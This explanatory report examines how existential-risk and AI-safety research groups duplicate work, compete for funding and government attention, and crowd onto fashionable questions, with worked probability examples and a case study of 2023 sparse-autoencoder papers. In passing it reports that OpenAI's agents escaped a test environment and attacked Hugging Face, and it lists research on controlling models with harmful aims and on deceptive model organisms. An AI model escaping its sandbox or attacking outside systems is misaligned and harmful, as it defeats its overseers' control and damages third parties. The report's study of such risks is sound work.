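# Coordination problems among existential-risk research groups: duplicated work, competition for government attention, and incompatible solutions

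## The research groups, their funders and the governments they address

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. More than a hundred organisations study such risks or propose remedies for them, and most now concentrate on artificial intelligence (AI). They include university institutes, nonprofit laboratories, think tanks, campaign groups, safety teams inside AI companies, and government institutes. In this report, "research group" means any of these organisations, even one whose staff spend most of their time on other work.

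These groups share an aim but have no common plan, which may lead to three problems. Groups may duplicate each other's work without planning to. They compete for government attention, meaning the limited time and agenda space of ministers, legislators and officials. They also make incompatible proposals, where a government cannot carry out both or one defeats the purpose of the other. The most often suggested remedy is coordination, in which groups remain separate but adjust their work to take account of what others do.

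### What counts as an existential risk

Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), a short survey by an American grantmaker, describes two common definitions of existential risk. The narrower one covers only human extinction. The broader one, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses, also includes any event that would greatly diminish what humanity and its descendants could achieve, such as a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. "Global catastrophic risk" is a looser term, and some writers apply it to events like the Second World War, which did enormous damage without changing humanity's long-run course.

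The case for treating existential risks as a separate class draws heavily on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit held that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war destroys all the history that might have followed. He thought most people would say the opposite. Some philosophers reject his view because they think preventing future people from existing is not a harm.

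Asteroids and supervolcanoes are existential risks, but few groups work on them. Open Philanthropy used the record of past mass extinctions to estimate the natural risk at roughly one in a million per century, and allowed that the true figure might be ten or a hundred times higher or lower. Its staff guessed, with very limited confidence, that new technologies such as engineered pathogens and intelligent machines carry much more risk.

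### What the groups produce

University institutes mostly produce papers and books. The best-known was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which closed in 2024. Its founder, Bostrom, wrote *Superintelligence* there, which brought AI risk to a wide readership. Nonprofit laboratories work on the AI models themselves. METR, an American one, gives AI systems long software and research tasks and records what they can finish without help. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* also describes METR's part in a 2026 investigation, with the nonprofit Redwood Research, into how OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

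Think tanks write for officials. For instance, the Institute for Progress published *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues), which lists measures for the US government ranging from disclosure rules for AI companies to diplomacy with China. Campaign groups address the public as well as officials. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it, which kept it in the news for weeks.

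Company safety teams study their employers' models, and the same companies also lobby. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shared a draft bill with Congress in 2026. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the bill would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules, which is known as federal preemption. Government institutes also test models, and they have the advantage of being part of the state they advise. The largest is the British AI Security Institute.

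A group can also change from one kind to another. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did mathematical research on AI for most of its history, then ended its technical programme in 2024 and became an advocacy organisation.

### From the first institutes to the government ones

MIRI is the oldest of the groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for AI, at first to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI more capable than people at any cognitive task. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, an academic history of the field and its donors, how the staff came to think that such a system might cause human extinction and began working in 2005 to prevent that.

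FHI's founding is usually dated to 2005, though Campos and Schiff put it in 2003. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge gives its founding date as 2012, but when Open Philanthropy asked about it in the autumn of 2013, it had a board, one employee and grant applications still under way. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), founded by Seth Baum and colleagues, was already operating by then, and FLI followed in 2014. Even the two largest organisations, FHI and MIRI, each spent only about $1.1 million a year, and all the groups working on catastrophic risk in general had combined budgets of a few million dollars.

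In 2015 Musk gave FLI $10 million and helped found OpenAI, which was then entirely nonprofit. A year later Open Philanthropy, led by Holden Karnofsky, began making grants on AI risk. The newcomers thought the technical problem of making AI safe was less intractable than MIRI did. Unlike MIRI, they also expected AI to improve gradually, so that researchers could learn from each generation of systems before the next arrived. Campos and Schiff trace many of the field's later quarrels over strategy to these two factual disagreements.

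The field also grew because people left organisations to do something differently, and the organisations they left usually kept operating. Dario Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic as its competitor. Paul Christiano also left OpenAI and set up the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. METR grew out of testing work that Beth Barnes began at the centre in 2022, and she announced METR's independence in September 2023.

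Governments were the last to get involved. Within a year of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, Britain and the United States had each announced an AI safety institute. The American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The European Union's AI Office and an institute in Beijing followed in 2024.

### How large the field is

The fullest public count is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how giving and careers can do the most good. It covers only groups that work on AI, not those that work on pandemics or nuclear war. It counts staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full working week.

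| | Organisations | FTEs | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 70 (67 active) | 629 (604 active) | 24% in organisations, 21% in FTEs |
| Policy, governance and advocacy | 49 | 500 | about 30% in both |

An earlier version of the post, which listed one group twice, gave 70 technical organisations with 645 FTEs (of which 68 organisations and 620 FTEs were active) and 45 non-technical ones with 489. The corrected post still shows these totals beneath its tables, so both sets of figures are in circulation, though the difference hardly matters. In 2022 the same author estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers, so the non-technical side has grown about fivefold in three years while the technical side has doubled.

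More than half of the technical groups listed have five people or fewer. The British institute, with 50, is the largest.

The author found the organisations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, then visited their websites and estimated the staff of each. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley counted about 18 technical FTEs there, while the table lists 10. The same reader noticed that many Chinese groups were missing, and argued that the method counts people at self-described AI safety organisations but misses academics who do the same work under another name. The table also overcounts in places. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute listed at 25 FTEs, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The author accepted that the count probably misses people. The undercount is likely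 the larger error, since a search for "AI safety" can miss whole university departments.

MATS Research, which trains newcomers to the field, commissioned a more thorough count in the spring of 2026, covering both staff and spending, and planned to publish it later that year. Until those results are public, no one can say much more than that roughly 1,100 people, and probably more, worked in the field in 2025.

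### Who pays

Most independent groups depend on grants, and a few donors supply most of the money. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, quickly became the main funder of work on AI risk and had given the field $330 million by 2023. Its money comes mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Typically, a group submits a proposal, a few grant officers judge it, often with outside advisers, and the group applies again when the money runs out. The grants can be large; Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

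Campos and Schiff see two weaknesses in this arrangement. The first is that the groups depend on their donors, which left those relying on Sam Bankman-Fried's giving exposed when his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022. The second is that the groups are close to the industry. Donors, researchers and AI executives often come from the same circles in Silicon Valley and Oxford, and share a background in effective altruism and the "rationalist" community that formed around Yudkowsky's writings. These ties have helped the groups get a hearing inside the companies, but they may discourage funders from backing work that the companies would find hostile. Some critics go further and call the field a near-monoculture.

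The tie to the industry is becoming financial as well. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. It plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund, and its seven founders have pledged 80 per cent of their own holdings, worth about $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Nobody knows how much of this will go to existential risk rather than global health or animal welfare, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares before the spring of 2027. The money would also shrink if the AI companies lost value. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One relayed an estimate of 10 per cent and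 would have guessed higher, if anything.

Companies fund their own safety teams, and governments fund their own institutes. In China, little private funding supplements the state's. Charities there must register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and the law places charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* concludes that independent safety groups in China have almost no money, although the country has more than 500 billionaires.

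Research groups are short of experienced staff as well as money. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that organisations lacked senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. METR has raised money but still struggles to hire. New funding may therefore increase competition for the few experienced people well before it increases the amount of research.

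### How groups reach officials

Research groups reach governments most directly through meetings. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, told the magazine *Intelligencer* that he used to fight for lawmakers' attention. After the Hugging Face attack and a resignation that drew wide attention to AI risk, a meeting in Washington with one member of Congress grew until about six had come in with questions. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by thezvi, quotes the account at length.

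Other ways to influence governments are reports, draft bills, testimony at hearings and, in the United States, election spending. Political action committees (PACs) raise money to support or oppose candidates. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), PACs that favour AI safety had become a major source of money in the midterm elections by October 2026, while Leading the Future, which had started with more than $100 million to discourage regulation, reported no new donations for the quarter.

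Few groups can use these routes well. In *The Flood*, Leicht says that a handful of advocacy organisations handle AI safety policy in Washington and have every incentive to protect their position. Because he is arguing for a wider range of groups, he has a reason to describe the existing ones as narrow, but the assets he lists (reputable PACs, contacts in Congress) do take years to build.

### Why a shared aim does not divide the work

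These groups might not divide the work among themselves even if they all want the same thing, and economists have a standard explanation for this. A lower risk of extinction benefits everyone, whoever brought it about, and nobody can charge for it. Open Philanthropy used this point in 2014 to explain that governments and firms neglect such risks because the harm would fall on the whole world, so no single actor has enough reason to pay for preventing it. The same reasoning applies among the groups that do work on these risks, because each group keeps the grants, staff and reputation it gains but shares the benefits of greater safety with everyone.

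Two groups could each work on question A, which is familiar to funders and popular with journals, or on question B, which nobody has studied. If both choose A, the second group adds little to what the first already does, and the world would gain if it moved to B. But the group that moved would give up a likely grant and a publishable result, while the group that stayed would benefit just as much from the resulting safety.

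This explanation is weaker here than it would be for firms. Many people in these groups took the job because they care about the aim, and someone who cares enough will move to B even if it leaves them worse off. Funders can also encourage such moves. Campos and Schiff say the field's grantmakers tend to ask what would have happened without the grant. By that reasoning, if ten other teams are pursuing a researcher's line of work, her results may be worth little, since one of those teams would probably have reached them anyway.

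Goodwill does not remove the other obstacles, though. Groups have to know what the others are doing, which is hard when there are scores of them and most have five people. They also have to agree on what A and B are worth, which is harder than in environmental campaigning, where groups can measure carbon emissions or the quality of a river. An extinction happens at most once, so Campos and Schiff expect funders and researchers to keep disagreeing about which work helps, however much they want to agree.

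People in the field sometimes disagree about whether a project reduces risk or increases it. Open Philanthropy once gave OpenAI $30 million. Critics said the grant sped up AI development and so raised the risk. Defenders said OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that serves the field, closed one of its main programmes because of serious concern about whether the programme had done good or harm.

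## When duplicated work is waste and when it is useful

Duplication means that two or more groups do substantially the same work without a plan to do so. Whether it wastes time and money depends on what the repeated work adds and what the groups could have done instead.

### What counts as duplication

Some useful kinds of work look like duplication. In replication, a group deliberately repeats a finished study to check its result. In parallel attempts, several groups try to solve the same problem, by the same or different methods. In independent checking, a group examines something that another group has also examined, such as an AI model, without relying on the other's findings. The categories can overlap. Two groups that use the same method on a problem without knowing about each other are making parallel attempts and also duplicating work.

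Suppose two teams publish the same result in the same month. If neither knew about the other, they duplicated work, though the second result still has some value because it makes an error in the first less likely. If they knew about each other and kept working separately to compare results, the overlap was planned, and the definition of duplicated work does not cover it. An outsider cannot tell which happened from the two papers alone.

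Whether it is wasteful for two institutes to test the same AI model depends on the tests they run. If both ask the same questions with the same settings, the second institute learns little except whether the first made a mistake. If one measures how well the model can hack and the other measures whether it helps people make pathogens, they aren't duplicating work.

Organisations that grade AI companies usually start from the same public documents, such as safety policies and published test results. If each organisation collects and reads these alone, they duplicate work. Deciding what grade a vague policy deserves takes judgement, so a second opinion may be useful.

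Groups can also duplicate work they cannot see. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new research private, so outsiders studying similar problems could not find out whether MIRI had already solved them.

### How much one more group adds

A group's marginal value is what it adds to the total, given what the others already do. This value falls as more groups work on the same question.

Suppose each group working on a question solves it with probability p, independently of the others. All n groups fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. The nth group makes a difference only if it succeeds and all the others fail, which happens with probability p(1 − p)^(n − 1). Each group therefore adds less than the one before it, even though they are all equally good.

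If p is 0.2, one group has a 20 per cent chance of solving the question, and five groups have a 67.2 per cent chance between them. The fourth group adds 10.2 percentage points and the fifth adds 8.2. If there are also many untried questions of equal value, and a group has a 10 per cent chance of solving any one of them, the fourth group contributes more by staying on the first question, but the fifth would contribute more by moving to a new one. Five groups on the first question would solve 0.67 questions on average, while four groups there and one elsewhere would solve 0.69.

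It can therefore be right for four groups to work on one question even when nobody is working on others. The right number is higher if that question matters more than the others. If solving it is worth twice as much as solving any of the others, seven groups should work on it and an eighth should work on a different one.

Extra groups also save time. If each group has a 20 per cent chance of success in any given year, one group takes five years on average to succeed, while with five groups the first success takes about a year and a half. This is a strong reason for parallel attempts if the answer is needed before AI systems become much more capable.

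Real groups are not independent, however, because many of their researchers read the same papers, trained under the same people and use the same methods. Suppose the groups all use a method that has a 50 per cent chance of being able to answer the question, and that if it can, each group has a 40 per cent chance of making it work. Any one group still has a 20 per cent chance of success, but extra groups now add much less.

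| Groups | Chance of success, independent groups | Added by the last group | Chance of success, shared method | Added by the last group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0 points | 20.0% | 20.0 points |
| 2 | 36.0% | 16.0 points | 32.0% | 12.0 points |
| 3 | 48.8% | 12.8 points | 39.2% | 7.2 points |
| 4 | 59.0% | 10.2 points | 43.5% | 4.3 points |
| 5 | 67.2% | 8.2 points | 46.1% | 2.6 points |

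If the groups all use the same method, the third group should move to an untried question, and adding more groups cannot raise the chance of success above 50 per cent. A group with a different method could be more useful than several that use the shared one.

The calculation counts only the first success, so it leaves out the value of confirming a result. Suppose a published finding has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and that a second team would agree with it 80 per cent of the time if it is right and 20 per cent of the time if it is wrong. Agreement then raises that chance to about 86 per cent, and disagreement lowers it to about 27 per cent. But if both teams use the same faulty measure, the second may be as likely to agree when the finding is wrong as when it is right, and its agreement would then not be evidence for the finding.

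All these probabilities are invented, because nobody knows the chance that a particular group will solve a particular problem in AI safety. The arithmetic shows what determines how many groups are too many, but it can't be used to calculate the actual number.

### The sparse-autoencoder papers of 2023

One well-documented case of overlapping work comes from interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside. Researchers want to know what each artificial neuron in a model responds to, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. This may be because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

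A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler neural network used to recover those concepts, which researchers call features. It learns to rebuild the model's internal activity from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. Its training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activity and heavy use of features.

Two teams published papers on this method within weeks of each other. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, from several small organisations including the nonprofit EleutherAI, published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published their paper on 4 October. Both teams were responding to an earlier Anthropic paper that had suggested this family of methods.

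The method was nearly the same in both papers, but the experiments differed. Cunningham and colleagues mostly studied two small public models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They had a language model write a description of each feature, then predict from the description where the feature would be active. By this measure the new features were easier to interpret than those from older methods, although the advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last. The team also edited the models' activity while the models completed sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to ...". Changing the answer took fewer edits with these features than with an older method.

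Bricken and colleagues studied only 512 neurons in a one-layer model, but trained their autoencoders on 8 billion samples of those neurons' activity. They trained a second model from a different random starting point to see if the same features would appear. Features matched much better across the two models than neurons did (median correlation 0.72 versus 0.46).

The teams therefore duplicated much of the work of developing the method, but tested it on different models and in different ways. They were also in contact. Bricken and colleagues call the other project a "parallel investigation", welcome the many findings that agreed, and thank several of its authors for comments. They credit Lee Sharkey, who co-wrote the September paper, and his collaborators with concentrating on sparse autoencoders when Anthropic was still exploring them as one of several approaches.

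Anthropic also invited outside researchers to comment, and one of them, Neel Nanda, replicated the core results on another one-layer model. He found that the pattern an autoencoder uses to detect a feature often differs from the pattern it uses to rebuild it. Cunningham and colleagues had forced the two patterns to be identical, while Bricken and colleagues had let them differ, so the repeated work helped show which version of the method was better.

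Many more groups then took up sparse autoencoders, applying them to Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and several open models (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*). By 2025 there were serious doubts about how useful they were. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised in ways that were absent from the training data. A linear probe, a much simpler tool that uses one direction in the model's activity to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, did this almost perfectly. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar requests.

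The DeepMind team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. It kept them as a tool for some jobs, such as finding misleading patterns in its data. The team said its own result alone would not have changed its plans. It was persuaded because other projects had also got poor results using sparse autoencoders for other kinds of detection, to steer models or to make models forget things. The parallel attempts helped researchers decide when to leave a method, a benefit that the arithmetic above does not count.

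One of those projects, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), dealt with detection. It found that simple alternatives did about as well as sparse autoencoders, even on tasks where sparse autoencoders had at first looked promising. In their forum post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team wrote that results repeatedly looked good until they searched hard for a strong alternative, and then the advantage disappeared.

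These checks came from overlapping teams, so they were less independent than the number of papers suggests. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both the DeepMind post and the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, and Nanda had also carried out the 2023 replication. This overlap does not make the findings wrong.

Korznikov and colleagues then tested whether the usual measures could show that an autoencoder had failed. They created artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four leading designs reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. They also trained autoencoders on real language models, holding some parts at or near random values to limit what the autoencoders could learn. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared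 with 0.90 for normal ones. For making precise changes to a model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72.

If these results hold up, teams that used the usual measures to confirm each other's findings provided weaker support than it seemed, because they would all have shared the same fault. Researchers still use the method; *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), for example, builds on it.

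The overlap between the two original papers probably wasted little effort, and it gave the field an early check on a method that many people were about to adopt. Serious waste is more likely to have come later, when many groups refined the same method and judged it by the same measures. But nobody appears to have estimated how much of that later work was duplicated, or what the researchers would have done instead. The claim that the field over-invested in the method is an informed guess by people who worked on it themselves.

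### Overlapping scorecards and model tests

Groups that assess AI companies overlap more visibly. FLI publishes an AI Safety Index that grades the leading companies, and SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates many of the same companies on how they manage risk. Both rely heavily on what the companies publish.

A second scorecard can be useful because a company can blame a single bad grade on one group's choice of criteria, but that is harder if another group reaches a similar grade using a different method. The benefit is smaller if both groups use the same documents. For example, if a safety policy promises tests that the company never runs, both groups might give credit for the promise, and a third group using the same policy would probably repeat the mistake. A group that interviewed employees would be more likely to discover that the tests were never run.

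The same reasoning applies to testing models. METR and the British AI Security Institute both test models from the leading companies, which also run their own tests. If two different tests each miss a dangerous ability 30 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, both will miss it only 9 per cent of the time. Two testers running the same test could both miss it almost 30 per cent of the time, because whatever made the first miss it would probably make the second miss it too.

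A second test is most useful when it differs from the first. An exact repeat makes sense if people doubt that the first tester was honest or competent, which is a real concern when a company tests its own product. Government institutes can also plan the overlap by testing models jointly.

People often assert that assessments of the same company duplicate each other, but they rarely measure the duplication. Counting the organisations that assess a company is easy, but measuring duplication requires comparing their criteria or tests item by item. To measure waste, someone would also have to find out whether the second assessment revealed anything new or changed anyone's decision.

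### Questions that few groups study

When too many groups work on the same questions, other questions may be neglected. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for neglected areas in the work of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They found 80 relevant papers that the companies published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each into the category that fitted best.

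| Research area | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving how models learn from human feedback | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Model organisms (models that researchers make misbehave in order to study them) | 1 |
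| Safety when many AI systems interact | 0 |
| Controlling models that may have harmful aims | 0 |

Fifty of the 80 papers fell into the two largest areas, partly for commercial reasons. Training on human feedback, for example, also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to embarrass their makers. Delaney and colleagues thought that companies would continue to have little incentive to work on model organisms, safety by design and interactions among many systems. They warned that funders who ignored what companies were likely to do might pay for the same research again.

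The count covers only published papers, which are an imperfect guide to effort. A paper by two people counts as much as one by twenty, and companies keep some safety research private, either to protect a commercial advantage or to avoid helping attackers. The count also leaves out most work done outside the companies. For instance, Redwood Research was already studying how to control models that may have harmful aims, an area where the companies had no papers.

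The count is also out of date, since it ended in July 2024. When the DeepMind team turned away from sparse autoencoders in 2025, it planned to take up model organisms of deception, among other subjects. One team's plan does not refute the forecast, but funders who still treated the area as empty because of the old count could have caused the duplication that Delaney and colleagues warned about.

More recent claims of neglect are harder to check. In 2026 a forum post called *PSA*, written by two people who work on AI safety but not on alignment, claimed that almost nobody was working directly on how to align superintelligent AI, which means getting systems far more capable than humans to act as humans intend. They could list only the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, probably a new group called Sequent, and some scattered individuals. They wrote that most other safety researchers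 test models, assess risks, work on policy or contribute in other indirect ways.

Several readers disagreed. One estimated that a few hundred people did direct alignment work, including those who study how to supervise AI systems or make them honest. Another asked why the Alignment Research Center's speculative work on interpretability should count when work that extended current interpretability methods did not. The authors later called their original title unnecessarily provocative and said they had no strong opinion about exactly which work should count.

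The marginal value of a new researcher depends on the definition. Under the narrow definition she joins a nearly empty field, while under the broad one she joins several hundred people, some of whom may already be trying her idea. The two sides also disagree about whether methods that work on today's models will still work on much more capable ones, and counting people cannot settle that.

Even a truly empty field may not be worth entering. In the earlier calculation, the fifth group moves to the untried question because it offers a 10 per cent chance of success. If the chance were 5 per cent, the group would do better to stay. Delaney and colleagues deliberately did not judge how promising each area was, and said that their paper alone could not identify good grants. Some questions have no one working on them because they offer little credit or money (discussed in the next section), and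 others because people have looked at them and seen no way to make progress.

### Soares on work that does not add up

Nate Soares of MIRI has argued that alignment research has almost the opposite problem from duplication, because the researchers' work is too different to combine. In his view, the range of possible approaches is enormous, and few people have an intuition about the problem that could lead to a solution. When someone with such an intuition does arrive, it usually takes them in a new direction, so they do not help the earlier researchers finish sooner.

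Soares illustrates this with a deliberately crude example. Suppose every researcher's vision would eventually succeed, but only after 30 years of study. The solution would arrive 30 years after the first researcher began, however many others joined, because success depends only on the time spent. In the earlier calculation, by contrast, five groups cut the average wait from five years to a year and a half because each had a new chance of success every year.

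The main reply to Soares is that most approaches will fail, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. Extra researchers may not speed up any single approach, but they make it more likely that someone is following one that works. Soares accepts part of this, since he hopes at least one of the many directions will turn out well.

Another reply is that if the value of research projects varies enormously, with most worth little and a few worth a great deal, running more projects should produce a much better best one. A reader who simulated this found that the expected value of the best project rose roughly in proportion to the number of projects. The rate depends on how extreme the variation is. In one standard model (a Pareto distribution with exponent α), the expected value of the best of n projects grows as n^(1/α), so if α is 2, doubling it takes four times as many projects. The reader also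 agreed with Soares that extra projects cannot help if each needs more time to pay off than is available.

Others think the researchers' habits are partly to blame. Academic reviewers expect authors to build on earlier work, whereas people who write on alignment forums can invent their own concepts and may be admired more for doing so. On this view, different customs would lead more researchers to build on each other's work. But another reader said that newcomers hide their own ideas because they think funders will pay only for work that fits an established agenda. Both accounts may be true of different people, but each is based only on personal experience.

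The history of sparse autoencoders suggests that Soares's description does not fit all safety research. Sharkey and his collaborators took up an idea from Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues built on their work, and Nanda released trained autoencoders and a tutorial so that others could start from what he had done. This research was cumulative, though it may have achieved less than people hoped. Soares's argument is more plausible for theoretical work on alignment, where researchers disagree about what a solution would look like and have few experiments to help them compare their ideas.

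### Hobbhahn's case for more organisations

In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn argued that AI safety needed more organisations. He had recently founded Apollo Research and admitted that this made him biased. He agreed that researchers should normally join an existing group, where there are people to learn from, but he did not think the situation was normal. Apollo was receiving more good applicants than it could hire, and the programmes that train newcomers were also rejecting strong candidates. He guessed that there were between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places for them, but said he had no solid method for the estimate.

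If he was right, duplication wastes less than the earlier calculation implies. In that calculation, the fifth group on a question added 8.2 points and could have added 10 elsewhere, so it should have moved. But if its members would otherwise do no safety research, the 8.2 points are a net gain. Hobbhahn was therefore content for new groups to start by replicating or extending other people's work, because they would learn to lead research by doing it. If an organisation failed, he thought, its staff could take what they had learned elsewhere.

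He also argued that safety research would probably need new organisations as well as existing ones to grow fast enough. A handful of existing organisations might be able to absorb a tenfold increase in researchers every four years or so, but he thought the problem required something closer to a tenfold increase every two years.

Hobbhahn considered the objection that the real shortage was of experienced mentors. He replied that people become mentors by practising, and that many fairly junior researchers would already do it well. MATS Research found a shortage of senior researchers in late 2025, which suggests that he was too optimistic. Money was also harder to get than he hoped. A grant officer at Open Philanthropy replied that the funder wanted to support more projects, including new organisations, but that someone who read his post and started one would not necessarily find it easy to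 raise money.

He also discussed the danger that a new organisation might speed up AI development, as critics said OpenAI had done. He thought funders could reduce that risk by choosing leaders with a record of caring about safety, and pointed out that small groups could not afford to train the most advanced models.

More organisations also make it harder for each to know what the others are doing. The 70 technical organisations in the 2025 count form 2,415 possible pairs, and one more organisation would add another 70. Most of those pairs don't need to talk, but a new group has to find out which organisations it should talk to. If its members joined existing organisations instead, they would learn much of this from their colleagues.

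Hobbhahn's argument is strongest for groups that bring in people who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. It is weaker when a new group hires its senior staff from existing groups, because those people were already doing safety research and the groups they leave may struggle to replace them.

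## How competition for credit leads groups to the same questions

A new group has to choose a question to work on, and the choice affects its income as well as its usefulness. One explanation for why some questions attract too many groups rests on four claims:

- Donors, employers and journalists reward groups for the attention their publications receive.
- Most of that attention goes to whoever publishes a result first, or most visibly.
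- Questions that are already in fashion promise the most attention.
- Groups cannot see each other's unfinished work.

If all this is true, groups will crowd into fashionable questions and hurry to finish before their rivals. Scientists call the credit for publishing first "priority", and the "priority rule" is the custom of giving most of the credit to the first discoverer. Scientists say they have been "scooped" when a rival publishes first.

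Universities reward publication. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) cites figures for early-career evolutionary biologists hired by the CNRS, a French research organisation. Those hired in 2013 had published 22 papers on average, compared with 12.5 for those hired in 2005.

Good intentions may not be enough to counter such incentives. Smaldino and McElreath built a computer model of competing laboratories in which nobody cheats or plans to cut corners. In the model, laboratories that publish more pass their methods on to more students and imitators. Weak methods produce publishable results faster, so they spread, and false findings become more common. Repeating other laboratories' studies slows the decline in methods but does not stop it.

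The model is about methods, but something similar could happen with questions. If groups that work on fashionable questions win more grants and train more newcomers, those questions will gain researchers even if nobody chose them to gain credit.

### Eight groups where four would be best

In the previous section's example, each group working on a question had a 20 per cent chance of solving it, independently of the others, and any group could switch to an untried question with a 10 per cent chance of success. The best number of groups for the first question was four.

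Now suppose that groups care only about credit. If several groups solve the question, one of them gets all the credit, and each is equally likely to get it. With n groups, somebody gets the credit with probability 1 − 0.8^n, so each group's expected credit is (1 − 0.8^n)/n.

| Groups | Chance that someone solves the question | Added by the last group | Expected credit per group |
|---|---|---|---|
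| 4 | 59.0% | 10.2 points | 14.8% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 8.2 points | 13.4% |
| 6 | 73.8% | 6.6 points | 12.3% |
| 7 | 79.0% | 5.2 points | 11.3% |
| 8 | 83.2% | 4.2 points | 10.4% |
| 9 | 86.6% | 3.4 points | 9.6% |

The fifth group can expect 13.4 per cent of the credit on this question and 10 per cent elsewhere, so it joins. The sixth, seventh and eighth also join, but the ninth would expect only 9.6 per cent and goes elsewhere. Eight groups therefore work on the question, when four would be best.

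The eighth group adds 4.2 percentage points to the chance of a solution but expects 10.4 points of credit. The other 6.2 points would otherwise have gone to the seven groups already working on the question. All eight groups solve 0.83 questions on average, whereas four on this question and four on untried ones would solve 0.99. Having eight groups on the question instead of four also raises the chance that at least two reach the answer, from 18 to 50 per cent.

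The result assumes that the groups are equally able and know how many others have joined. It also assumes that there are enough untried questions for each group to have its own, that every question brings the same credit when solved, and that confirming a result or reaching it sooner adds no value.

The number of groups that join the first question depends heavily on what groups want and on what is fashionable. If fashion doubled the credit for that question without making it any more important, 19 groups would join. If groups cared equally about their credit and about what they add, only five would. Moderate goodwill would therefore remove most of the crowding in this example, if groups could tell how much they were adding.

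Groups can crowd onto the same question without secrecy. The eight groups do so even though each knows exactly how many others there are. Secrecy matters more for rushing, because a group that could see its rivals were far behind would have no reason to hurry.

### How credit can also spread researchers out

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that competition for credit can also lead researchers to choose different methods. If every scientist chose the method most likely to succeed, nobody would try the alternatives. But a scientist who wants credit has a reason to try a less promising method that few others are using, because she has fewer rivals.

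In the calculation, too, the ninth group leaves the first question because it wants credit. A group that cared only about solving something itself would stay, because its own chance of success there is 20 per cent however many others join.

Michael Strevens, another philosopher, defended the priority rule in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). He argued that when a second success adds little to the first, the rule distributes researchers efficiently because it rewards them roughly according to what society gains from them. In the example, giving full credit to every group that succeeds would keep all the groups on the first question, while crediting only the first group to succeed would keep eight. A harsher rule, which gave a group credit only if no other group succeeded, would make each group's expected credit equal to what it adds, and four groups would join.

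The priority rule therefore works better than rewarding every success, though it still attracts too many groups here. Strevens's defence of the rule is weaker in fields where published results are often wrong, because a second success is more useful there as a check on the first.

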